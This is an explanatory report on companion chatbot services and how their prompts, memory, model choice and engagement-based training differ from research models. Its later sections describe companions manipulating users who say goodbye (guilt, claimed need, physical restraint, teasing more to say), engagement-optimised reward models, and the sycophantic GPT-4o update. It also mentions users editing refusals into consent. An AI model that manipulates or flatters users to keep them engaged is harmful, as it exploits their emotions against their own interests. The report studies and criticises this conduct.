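# Companion chatbots: how consumer persona-based AI products behave compared with research models

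## What companion chatbots are and what they are compared with

A companion chatbot is a consumer AI service built for an ongoing social, romantic or role-play relationship with a persona. The persona may be a friend, a partner, a therapist or a character from a novel, and the user returns to it over weeks or months. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok use similar technology but are built for many tasks, from drafting emails to writing code. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) says that an assistant's session closes after a question, while a companion has a persistent character and a relationship to continue. Dmytro Klochko, who runs the companion app Replika, says it is building "AI that cares" while everyone else is building "AI that thinks".

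Most of what researchers know about the safety of language models comes from putting test questions to a model by itself, in its default character of a helpful assistant. It is unclear how far the results carry over to companion chatbots, such as an AI girlfriend.

### The technology in brief

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers first pretrain it by running it on a huge collection of books, websites and other writing, and adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts well. A newly pretrained model will continue almost any text in almost any voice, which makes it a poor chatbot.

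Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company can fine-tune on helpful answers to make an assistant, or on dialogue between characters to make a role-play partner. Training on human preferences usually follows. People compare replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which reply they would pick, and developers train the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The result depends heavily on whose preferences developers use. People tend to like being agreed with, so this step can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not.

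The model's weights normally stay fixed while a user chats, and only the text it receives changes from one turn to the next. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. On a companion service, it can include the persona. The context window is the most text that the model can take in at once, and the instructions, persona and conversation must all fit inside it. When a chat grows too long, the oldest messages drop out unless the service has stored them and feeds them back. This forgetting matters more in a companion than in an assistant, because users expect a partner to remember their shared past. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) reports that many services of this kind sell larger context windows to subscribers.

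### Three kinds of service

On a character platform, users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. Character.AI is the best-known example. A platform can hold hundreds of thousands of characters, including film and anime figures, celebrities and original characters, and the company that runs it did not write most of them. Visitors browse a list, read a short profile and start chatting. The profile typically shows how many messages a character has received, but most platforms hide the full text that defines its personality. The person chatting therefore often does not know what instructions the model has received, and the company may never have read them either.

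A single-companion app gives each user one lasting private companion. In Replika, for example, the user customises one persona, which keeps a long-term memory and talks by text or voice. Wei and colleagues treat this as a different sort of product and left Replika out of their study of 16 character platforms. The distinction is useful because trying a dozen characters in an evening is closer to reading fiction or gaming than confiding in the same persona for three years is, although plenty of people on character platforms do settle on a favourite.

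Some companies offer both a general assistant and companion characters, sometimes in the same app. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani. Meta offers AI characters alongside its ordinary assistant in its social apps. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report that Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) prepared for state legislators, Meta has announced settings that let parents block particular characters or turn off all character chats.

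The idea of a companion chatbot is much older than the current technology. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed, and some users believed it understood them. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, designed mainly for long-term emotional connection. Replika followed in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces it to a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Companion chatbots were therefore already established when ChatGPT launched, though most now run on the same general type of large language model as general assistants.

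### How large the services are

User counts for these services are hard to compare, mainly because companies count different things. In a sworn declaration filed in October 2026, after Character.AI entered bankruptcy, its chief executive, Colin Adams, put the service at about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Another filing in the case lists about 163 million users, but that number includes everyone who has left. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) gives a third count, the 21 million user accounts that go to the buyer. The 12 million figure is the best measure of how many people use the service now, although Adams did not say whether the company took the measurement before or after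 it closed open-ended chat to under-18s.

Replika's user totals have the same problem, because they are not counts of active users. Replika claims on its website to have more than 42 million users worldwide, and *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (MindSite News, February 2026) gave a company figure of over 30 million. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) gave a company figure of 2 million active users, with 500,000 paying subscribers, in July 2023. That figure is more than three years old, but it gives some idea of how far a lifetime total can exceed the number of people who still use the app.

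For the smaller platforms, the only usage data available is web traffic. Wei and colleagues list JanitorAI at 102.8 million visits a month and give Character.AI's figure only as "over 100 million". SpicyChat had 34.4 million, and Botify AI, the smallest of the 16 platforms, had about half a million. One person can make dozens of visits, so these figures rank the platforms by traffic but don't measure how many people use them.

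Companion chatbots have far fewer users than ChatGPT, the largest assistant. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had reached one billion monthly users by June 2026 (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). That is roughly 80 times Character.AI's monthly audience.

### Two contrasts

In this report, a research model is a language model tested outside any consumer product, through its weights or a developer interface. The term describes the test conditions, so the same weights can be a research model in a university lab and also produce the replies in a dating app.

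People who say that companion chatbots are less safe than ordinary AI often have two differences in mind at once. The first is between a product and a bare model. A consumer service adds a product layer to the model: persona, memory, filters, interface, age checks and notifications. The second is between a companion and an assistant, which developers build for different purposes. These differences can vary independently, which gives four cases.

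| | Research model (tested alone) | Product (tested through the consumer service) |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion** | An open role-play model that a researcher downloads and questions directly | A Character.AI character, questioned on the website |
| **Assistant** | An OpenAI model, questioned through the developer interface | ChatGPT, questioned through its app |

Moving across a row adds the product layer and keeps the purpose the same. The added layer could make behavior better or worse. A filter may stop a reply that the bare model would have given, while a persona or a long shared history may draw out one it would have refused. Moving down a column changes the purpose and keeps the test conditions the same.

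Differences are harder to explain when a study compares cells on the diagonal. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 test questions to characters on their 16 platforms and found that 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, against an average of 17.7% for a set of general language models. The platforms belong in the top right cell and the general models in the bottom left, so the two averages cannot show what causes the gap. Wei and colleagues suggest more than one possible cause. Many platforms fine-tune their models for less restricted dialogue, including sexual content, which may weaken the models' safety training. Role-play is also a well-known way to get around a model's safeguards, and on these platforms the model is always in role. Weak filters or a cheaper or older underlying model could also account for some of the gap.

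Other studies compare consumer products with each other. JCOTS cites a test of 25 consumer chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants, in which researchers simulated adolescents in crises such as suicidal thoughts or sexual assault. The general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and the companions 22.2% of the time. Because all 25 were consumer products, the lack of a product layer on one side cannot explain the gap. But the two groups also differ in their underlying models, safeguards and funding, so the test does not isolate the effect of the companion role. That would require testing the same model in the same app, once as an assistant and once in character. Products like Grok and Meta's apps come closest to allowing this, provided the company uses the same model for both.

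### Is "companion" a useful category for policy?

JCOTS concludes in its report that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint". It recommends that any Virginia law define "AI chatbot" broadly enough to cover both.

Part of the argument is that general-purpose chatbots have also been involved in harm. Two teenagers, aged 13 and 14, died by suicide after interacting with Character.AI, but other deaths have involved ChatGPT, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. JCOTS also cites UK research in which only 5% of those who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship, so a law limited to companion products would miss most of this use. In a six-month interview-style study that JCOTS describes, people who began with practical tasks often drifted into something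 more intimate, and some became dependent.

JCOTS attributes the risk to language models themselves and to features that general assistants share: sycophancy, human-like self-presentation, prompts that prolong a conversation, and exits that make leaving awkward. Developers of general assistants also train for personality. Anthropic, for example, says it wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users but does not want them to mistake it for more than it is. If the features cause the harm, the law should address them, however the product is marketed. JCOTS therefore suggests exempting operators that demonstrate adequate safeguards, or chatbots with structural limits, such as keeping no memory between conversations.

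This argument is strong against a definition based on marketing but weaker against one based on function, such as the definition in House Bill 635, one of the two Virginia bills under study. The bill would have covered systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions and keeping up personal dialogue. JCOTS correctly calls it the narrower of the two bills, but a general assistant with its memory switched on might well meet its definition when a lonely user talks to it every night.

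The JCOTS report itself contains some of the best evidence for keeping the categories apart. JCOTS concedes that companion chatbots carry heightened risks, citing mainly the crisis test above, and adds that companions more often claim to be sentient and engage in sexual conversation. Wei and colleagues give a different reason. They note that unsafe content is not always a fault in fiction, since a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. A villain who threatens the hero is what the user wanted, whereas an assistant that threatened someone asking about tax would be broken. A tester who ignores this difference will mark some good fiction as a safety failure. JCOTS can reply that it wants rules about design features rather than content, which seems right for break reminders or crisis referrals.

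Much of the disagreement depends on whether one cares about the number of people harmed or the rate. If Character.AI's users came to serious harm ten times as often as ChatGPT's, a figure chosen only for illustration, ChatGPT would still account for about eight times as many cases because it has 80 times the users. A legislature that regulated only companions would then leave most of the harm unregulated. A parent choosing an app, or a researcher trying to find out what goes wrong, needs the separate rates, which are hidden when the categories are combined. Pooling the 25 chatbots in the crisis test with equal weight gives an appropriate response rate of roughly 45%, which is about twice the companions' rate and little more than half the assistants'.

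## How a companion service produces a reply

Suppose someone has been talking to a pirate captain on a character platform for a month and types "I had a horrible day". The service combines this message with the captain's personality description, some saved notes and the recent conversation. It sends this much longer text to a language model and may filter the result before showing it. A researcher who sends the model only the original message is testing one step of this process. The other steps could each account for part of the gap that Wei and colleagues found between characters and general models.

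### The character card

A character card is the text that defines a persona, and the service includes it in the model's input at every turn. It usually contains a description, an opening scene and some sample dialogue. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for outside developers who submit models to the character platform Chai, gives a simple version with a name, a persona and an example conversation. Chai has about 5 million user-made characters, and the guide tells developers that their model will have to play millions of them.

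Sample dialogue can strongly influence the reply, because a language model continues the text it receives. If the captain insults the user in every sample line, his next line will probably contain an insult too, even if he is kind-hearted in the description.

The opening scene is normally the first message in the chat, written by the character's creator. Lee and Joseph examined 2.1 million of these greetings, written by around 1 million users, in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI*. So the first thing a Character.AI user reads usually comes from an amateur writer rather than the company or its model. Wei and colleagues also found that some characters gave a fixed first response to any question, which is partly why they asked each question twice.

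A research model normally has no character card, but a researcher can easily supply one. Anthropic's guide to keeping Claude in character, for example, recommends listing common scenarios and the expected responses in the prompt. Getting the card that a platform uses is harder because most platforms hide the full definitions, so a researcher can test a similar character but usually not the one that people are talking to.

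### Putting the prompt together

The prompt is everything the model receives for one turn. Character.AI builds billions of prompts a day, according to Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of the company's engineering post. The inputs include the character, the type of chat, pinned memories, attributes of the user, the persona the user is playing and the whole conversation history. They also include any experiments the company is running, so if two people talk to the same character at the same time, their prompts could be built differently.

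*Prompt Poet*, a tool Character.AI released for building prompts, fills in a template made of named parts. Its sample template opens with standing instructions that give the model the character's name and tell it to be helpful and never harmful. If the user is speaking, the template adds a request for short answers. If a classifier (a program that sorts messages by topic) detects a homework question, the template adds sample answers about homework. Past messages come next, then the new message, and finally the character's name followed by a colon, so the most natural continuation is the character's next line.

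A service could use the same branching to insert crisis guidance whenever a message mentions self-harm. The bare model might well do worse than the product then, since the researcher's prompt would lack that guidance. But a card that describes someone cruel or seductive tends to make the product do worse than the bare model. It is hard to tell which effect is larger on a given platform without seeing the assembled prompt.

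### What fits in the window

Developers measure the context window in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the reply has to fit inside it along with the prompt. The user guide for Storychat, another character service, gives free accounts a base capacity of 8K, or about 8,000 tokens. Suppose a service with a window of that size spends 1,200 tokens on the card and 800 on stored memories, and reserves 300 for the reply. The rest is available for recent dialogue:

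8,000 − 1,200 − 800 − 300 = 5,700 tokens

At 75 tokens a message, or roughly 55 words, that space holds 76 messages, 38 from each side. If each side sends one message a minute, it fills in 38 minutes. In a chat that lasts all evening, something the user said at the start could be gone well before the end.

Storychat sells more room to subscribers. The table applies the same overheads to each of its plans.

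| Storychat plan | Window (tokens) | Left for dialogue | Messages of 75 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 8,000 | 5,700 | 76 |
| Silver | 16,000 | 13,700 | 182 |
| Gold | 32,000 | 29,700 | 396 |
| Platinum | 64,000 | 61,700 | 822 |
| Highest setting | 1,000,000 | 997,700 | 13,302 |

Expanding the context window from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens more than doubles the dialogue it can hold, because the character card stays the same size. But the service has to process a long prompt again at every turn, and Storychat warns that deeper memory uses up a subscriber's weekly allowance faster. Chai's developer guide lists a default window of only 512 tokens. The persona may fill up to half of it, which leaves room for about three messages.

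When the prompt gets too long, the service has to cut part of it, and its developers choose what to cut first. Chai always keeps the persona, trimming the end if it runs over the limit, and drops the sample dialogue as the real conversation grows. In *Prompt Poet*, developers give each part a truncation priority, and the tool cuts the oldest chat messages first.

*Prompt Poet* also tends to cut more than it needs to. Producing a reply takes less computation when the prompt starts with the same text as last time, because the provider can reuse the earlier work. Dropping one old message per turn would change the text near the start every time, so *Prompt Poet* removes a larger block and then keeps the cutting point fixed for several turns. If the block in the example were 1,500 tokens, removing it would cut 20 messages at once, taking the dialogue in the prompt from 76 messages to 56 before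 it built up again.

The messages that get cut include the user's own disclosures. A user might mention being 15, or having stopped eating, in the third message. By the hundredth, that remark has dropped out of the prompt unless the service or the user saved it, but the full description of a flirtatious captain is still there. The model then replies without information that might have led it to respond well, so this is a product failure that has little to do with the model's weights. A test that asks a research model one question at a time can't detect it.

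A service could retain some facts another way. Groeneveld's list of ingredients includes user attributes, so a service that knows someone's age from their account could put it in every prompt, but the account has no field for recording that they had a bad month.

### How services store memories

Services use a few methods, often in combination, to retain information from messages that no longer fit in the context window. In one method, a language model summarises the older messages, and the service keeps the summary after the messages themselves drop out. This saves a lot of space but loses detail, and the losses add up if later summaries condense earlier ones. In a pirate story, a summary will probably keep the mutiny and the treasure, but it might leave out the user's remark about skipping meals because it didn't affect the plot.

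Retrieval is more selective. The service saves many short facts, searches them when a new message arrives, and adds only the relevant ones to the prompt. Landwehr, Doggett and Weber, in *Memories for Virtual AI Characters*, built a system that condenses raw text into memories and retrieves them to write a character's replies. Using a fact-checking process built on GPT-4, they found that the replies were grounded in the retrieved memories. But a reply can be faithful to those memories and still go wrong if the search misses a relevant one. For example, a search based on "I had a horrible day" might miss something the user wrote three weeks ago about an eating disorder, because the two messages have no obvious connection.

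Pinning lets the user choose what the service keeps, by marking a message or writing a note. Storychat, for instance, gives its Gold subscribers 5K for automatic summaries and 1K for pinned memory. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, a guide to a text adventure game, describes a memory system that combines automatic summaries with a memory bank. Latitude's reason is that choices in the game become meaningless if the AI forgets them "after a few thousand tokens".

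Character.AI has added memory tools gradually. In May 2025 it gave all users a field for key information about themselves or the character, but did not guarantee perfect recall (Wang, 2025, *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*). The fan blog Robo Rhythms collected complaints that the field held only 400 characters and was empty again in a new chat (*Character AI Adds Chat Memories*). In May 2026 the company introduced pins for key messages, a "Facts" feature that collects details automatically, and a display of what is filling the memory. Subscribers get twice as many pins (Kim, 2026, *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny*).

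Kim's examples of what to save are plot twists, backstories, and characters' quirks and relationships, which make sense for a storytelling tool. A user could also pin "I am 15", but I doubt that many do, and someone in distress is unlikely to pause to pin a message saying so.

General assistants have memory too. When the setting is on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* notes that it does not retain every detail. Memory therefore separates both kinds of product from research models more than it separates companions from assistants. A research model starts each test with no history unless the researcher writes one.

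### From the model's output to the screen

The model now writes the reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce a kind reply on one attempt and a cold one on the next.

The service may generate one reply, or several candidates from which it picks the one it predicts will keep the user engaged. It may also switch between models. In an interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, described making a chatbot both smart and funny by sending half of the requests to a smart model and half to a funny one. The character the user knows then comes from both models, so a researcher who tested each model separately, however thoroughly, would not have tested the mixture.

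Filters may then block or replace the reply before the user sees it. Replies often contain more than speech. Wei and colleagues describe platforms where messages also narrate the character's actions, expressions and state of mind.

On many platforms the user can then reject the reply and generate another, which raises the chance of seeing an unsafe one. If a character has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe reply to some message, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A test that records one answer would score that character as 95% safe, but a user who keeps regenerating to get an unsafe reply will probably see one before long.

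Users have even more influence when they can edit the character's messages. The edited text goes into the history, and the model next receives it as something the character said. A user can therefore get a story past a refusal by rewriting the refusal as consent. Researchers can do something similar through a developer interface. Anthropic's guide, for example, describes writing the start of Claude's reply in advance to keep it in role. Standard safety tests rarely include edited messages, and a user who edits them is partly responsible for the result, so it is awkward to count that result as a failure of the product.

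### Which models the services run

Character.AI trained its own models at first. According to a summary of a talk about its engineering in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the company built foundation models "from day zero" and controlled the whole process from pretraining onwards. Ellis (2025) describes an in-house family called Kaiju, with models of 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired 32 of its researchers, including the entire pretraining team.

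Character.AI then turned to models that other developers had released openly. Futurism reported that Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, told Wired the company now relied more on open-source models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. *Post-training image models for fandom* (September 2026), a post on the company's blog, said that it trains open models further to suit its users across all its products, "including chat". Research on open models is therefore more relevant to Character.AI than it used to be, but the company's versions are not the same as the original models, and the further training could change how they respond to a user in trouble.

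Character.AI shows users "chat styles" instead of model names. The fan blog Robo Rhythms, in *Character AI’s August 2025 Update Adds PipSqueak, Filter Tweaks, and New Tools* (2025), described the first PipSqueak as a smaller cousin of an existing model, DeepSqueak. PipSqueak 2 became the default for free accounts in April 2026. PipSqueak 3 followed on 28 September, along with ShortSqueak, a style for brief, casual messages. The announcement, *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), says that PipSqueak 3 is smarter and keeps better track of a chat, but does not name the underlying model. The company has replaced its default twice since 2025, so tests of the default from that year did not examine the current one.

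The model behind a paying user's chat may also change within a day. The cheaper subscription, at $4.99 a month, includes a daily allowance of messages on premium styles such as DeepSqueak. When the allowance runs out, the chat switches back to PipSqueak 3, so a different model starts generating the same character's replies mid-conversation.

Wei and colleagues report that some platforms let users choose the underlying model and adjust settings such as temperature and maximum reply length, while others disclose neither the model nor the settings. They kept the defaults where settings were adjustable. This is a reasonable way to test a platform, but a user who has picked another model may get quite different behavior from the same card.

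### When a companion changes overnight

Changing the model can alter how a character talks while the name and picture stay the same. People who have spent a year with one character therefore have reason to worry about any change, even an improvement, though people who use an assistant to write code may be glad of a better model.

In early 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play. According to the blogger giovanh (2023), users noticed features breaking in January as the company began filtering conversations. On 12 February its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that the filters were "here to stay" and necessary for safety. She told Vice that the company had never positioned Replika as an app for sexual role-play, and had wanted to stop romantic use when it noticed the trend in 2018. But giovanh also cites her as saying that most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their Replika, so the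 change affected the main way paying customers used it.

Many users reacted as if they had lost someone. TheGamer reported that Replika's Reddit forum had pinned a post with suicide hotline contacts. It also described a parent whose non-verbal autistic daughter had been using the app with filters already on. The daughter still noticed a difference after the update, and the parent had to take the app away because she "misses her friend" too much. If that account is right, the update changed more than the sexual content.

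De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the episode to study these relationships. They found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. In an abstract for a talk on the study, De Freitas reported that removing the feature led customers to see their companion as no longer the same individual. This evidence is useful because the company made a real change to existing relationships, rather than asking people to imagine one. The findings about closeness and mourning need more caution, because active users liked the app enough to keep using it and people don't always predict accurately how they will feel after a loss.

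Replika's users have also developed ways of coping with updates. The researcher Rocha read several years of discussions on the same forum, and Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports that users there discussed how to guide a partner through a system update. These users are treating the companion as someone who persists through the change and needs help with it. Others conclude instead that the old companion is gone, and both reactions seem to be common.

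Character.AI's switch to PipSqueak 2 produced a milder backlash. The company retired some older styles at once, scheduled others for removal and moved existing chats to the new one. PiunikaWeb (2026) found a critical Reddit post with over a thousand upvotes, and complaints about repetition, overdramatic description and replies that only paraphrased the user. One user told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized". Most of these complaints were about quality. A popular Reddit post is also weak evidence of how the average user felt. The company was more careful with PipSqueak 3 in September, using the new style for new chats but leaving existing chats on the style their users had chosen.

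The pending sale of Character.AI may bring a bigger change. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. It has since found a buyer, and a court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will take over the AI models as well as the app, and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. The pirate captain's card and past conversations would therefore survive, but the new owner could still change the model, the standing instructions or the filters. The captain might then answer the same message quite differently.

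## How companion services train for engagement and earn money

A chatbot playing a pirate captain could answer "I had a horrible day" with sympathy, a joke or a plot twist. The kind of reply a user tends to get depends partly on the target the company used when it trained the model or chose among the model's replies. Developers of general assistants often pay people to compare replies. A companion company can also track whether the user kept chatting, which is a cheaper signal.

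A company that uses this signal is training for engagement, meaning how much and how long people use a service. The clearest published example is from the character platform Chai. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from the behavior of Chai's users and then tested it on them.

### Labels from user behavior

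The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels. Training on ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. Paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from 50 million partial conversations on the app.

Their main label records whether the conversation continued. A reply gets a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and a 0 if not. With K = 2, the last two replies in every conversation count as failures and all the earlier ones as successes. The reward model reads a reply along with the recent conversation and estimates the probability that its label is 1:

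R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, recent conversation)

Many of the errors in these labels are harmless. People stop chatting because dinner is ready or the bus has arrived, and over millions of conversations those interruptions affect good and bad replies about equally. Goodbyes are a worse problem. If the user says goodnight and the captain answers "Sleep well", the user has no reason to write back, so the reply gets a 0. If he answers "Wait, there's something I never told you", the user probably does write back, and the reply gets a 1. A reply that persuades someone to log off and phone a friend also gets a 0.

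The reward model also uses only the last 256 tokens of the chat, or about three messages of 75 tokens each, so anything the user disclosed earlier can't affect the score. Irvine and colleagues chose this length after finding that 512 tokens did no better.

They tried two other labels. One scores a reply 0 if the user asked for a replacement and 1 otherwise. The other uses the star ratings that Chai requests for about 5% of replies.

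### Choosing the best of N

Chai's reward model left the chatbot's weights alone. At each turn the chatbot wrote N candidate replies, and the service showed the user the one with the highest score:

r* = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

Chai used N = 4. Raising N to 16 made conversations about 14% longer, but each doubling of N doubles the cost of generating replies. Adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%.

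The usual kind of preference training does change the weights. It looks for the model π that maximises

E[R(r)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. In the second, π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

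Suppose the starting model begs the user to stay in 5% of its answers to a goodbye, and the reward model gives begging a 1 and everything else a 0. With best-of-4, the user sees begging whenever at least one of the four candidates contains it:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

Best-of-N can show a kind of reply at most N times as often as the model writes it, so the limit here is 20%. Training the weights has no such limit. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, begging rises from 5% to 12.5% of replies, and with β = 0.25 it rises to 74%.

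These formulas work the same way for a companion and an assistant, and the developer decides what R measures. But the choice of method affects comparisons between a product and a research model. Best-of-N applies the engagement target in the product layer, so a researcher who downloaded the chatbot in this example and tested it without that layer would see begging 5% of the time, while people using the app would see it almost four times as often.

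### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned Chai users to the chatbot alone or the chatbot with a reward model. Most tests ran for about twelve hours and compared mean conversation length. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether the chat continued raised the mean by 51%, and one trained on the same number of retry labels raised it by 21%.

A longer test followed new users for thirty days, with a separate group for each reward model.

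| What the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in the last column are relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would normally have been active on day 30, a 30% increase makes it 13. Each change has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real.

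Of the three reward models, the one that prolonged conversations most was the worst at bringing users back. This may be because an irritating or confusing reply can lead the user to send more messages, to complain or explain again, while making them less likely to return. "Engagement" therefore covers at least two goals that can conflict, longer conversations and returning users, and simply making every chat longer may not help a company keep its subscribers.

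The paper's abstract claims conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in the results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. In one place the text still has "X%" where a result should be. The mean also excludes every conversation of more than 100 messages. This is statistically sound, because a few very long conversations would distort the mean. On one day in October 2022, half the conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had over 5,000. But the cutoff also removes the people for whom the effects of heavy use are most worrying. The paper assumes that users who chat for longer are enjoying themselves, and none of its measurements would show whether someone felt worse afterwards.

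### Targets at other companies

Microsoft had a similar target for XiaoIce years earlier. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) defines conversation-turns per session as the average number of turns in one session, and treats a larger number as better engagement. The developers averaged it over one to six months because they wanted long-term engagement and thought few people would return to a bland chatbot. They also noted that giving XiaoIce practical skills tended to lower the number at first because users finished their tasks sooner, which a developer of a general assistant would normally want.

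Shum, He and Li's *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that sessions with XiaoIce in China averaged 23 turns, and that the longest had 7,151 turns and lasted over 29 hours. The paper presents such long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users in their daily lives, but a session's length alone doesn't show that the user benefited.

Other companion companies may not train their models the way Chai and XiaoIce did. Character.AI has said that it trains open models further to suit its users, but it could be training on chat length, ratings, the judgments of paid raters or some mixture. Chai's paper is also more than three years old and describes a model that is tiny by current standards. A company's incentives and its chatbots' behavior are some evidence of what it trains for, but neither is conclusive.

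### When users say goodbye

Goodbyes are a good place to look for such evidence, because the user wants to leave and the company may want them to stay. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 farewells from each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The farewells were therefore simulated, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers then judged whether the companion's answer was manipulative.

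Researchers classified 37.4% of the answers from five of the six apps as manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative answers.

The category of manipulative answers is broad. About a third used the most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might do innocently. Others told the user that leaving would hurt the companion, or described physically holding the user back. On a character platform, holding someone back may be part of the role-play, as when a captain grabs a sailor's arm, but it is harder to excuse when the user has said they need to log off.

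Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its continuation label would reward this behavior. That is evidence against blaming engagement training, but Chai may have changed its methods after 2023, and the researchers accessed it through a developer interface that may not have matched the app. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the behavior comes from optimization, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning. Training on fiction alone could produce it, since characters in novels often say "don't go" and a model trained on romantic dialogue will have seen many examples.

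To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell, received one of six scripted replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these tactics or a neutral line, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

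| Answer to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is based on message counts, where the baseline is close to zero. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half of chatting. That could still add up for someone who says goodbye every evening, but many users never say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues looked for farewells in three sets of chats and found them in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, although the share was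 higher in long conversations.

Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages from people who stayed. When the researchers read 250 of the continued chats, they found that 75% of the participants had restated that they were leaving and 43% had answered politely. Some had told the chatbot they would be back.

Users' resentment depended heavily on the tactic. Restraint and neediness made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others about the app and to say that the company deserved to be sued. Hinting that there was more to say kept people in the chat longest and produced no measurable backlash. A company that monitored complaints would therefore drop the tactics that provoke them and keep the most effective one. A third experiment found the hint equally effective after five-minute and fifteen-minute chats, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship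 with the chatbot.

This study compares companions with each other. It included no general assistants, so it can't show that companions are worse at letting people go.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, on users' reactions. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Critics find much the same faults in companion chatbots.

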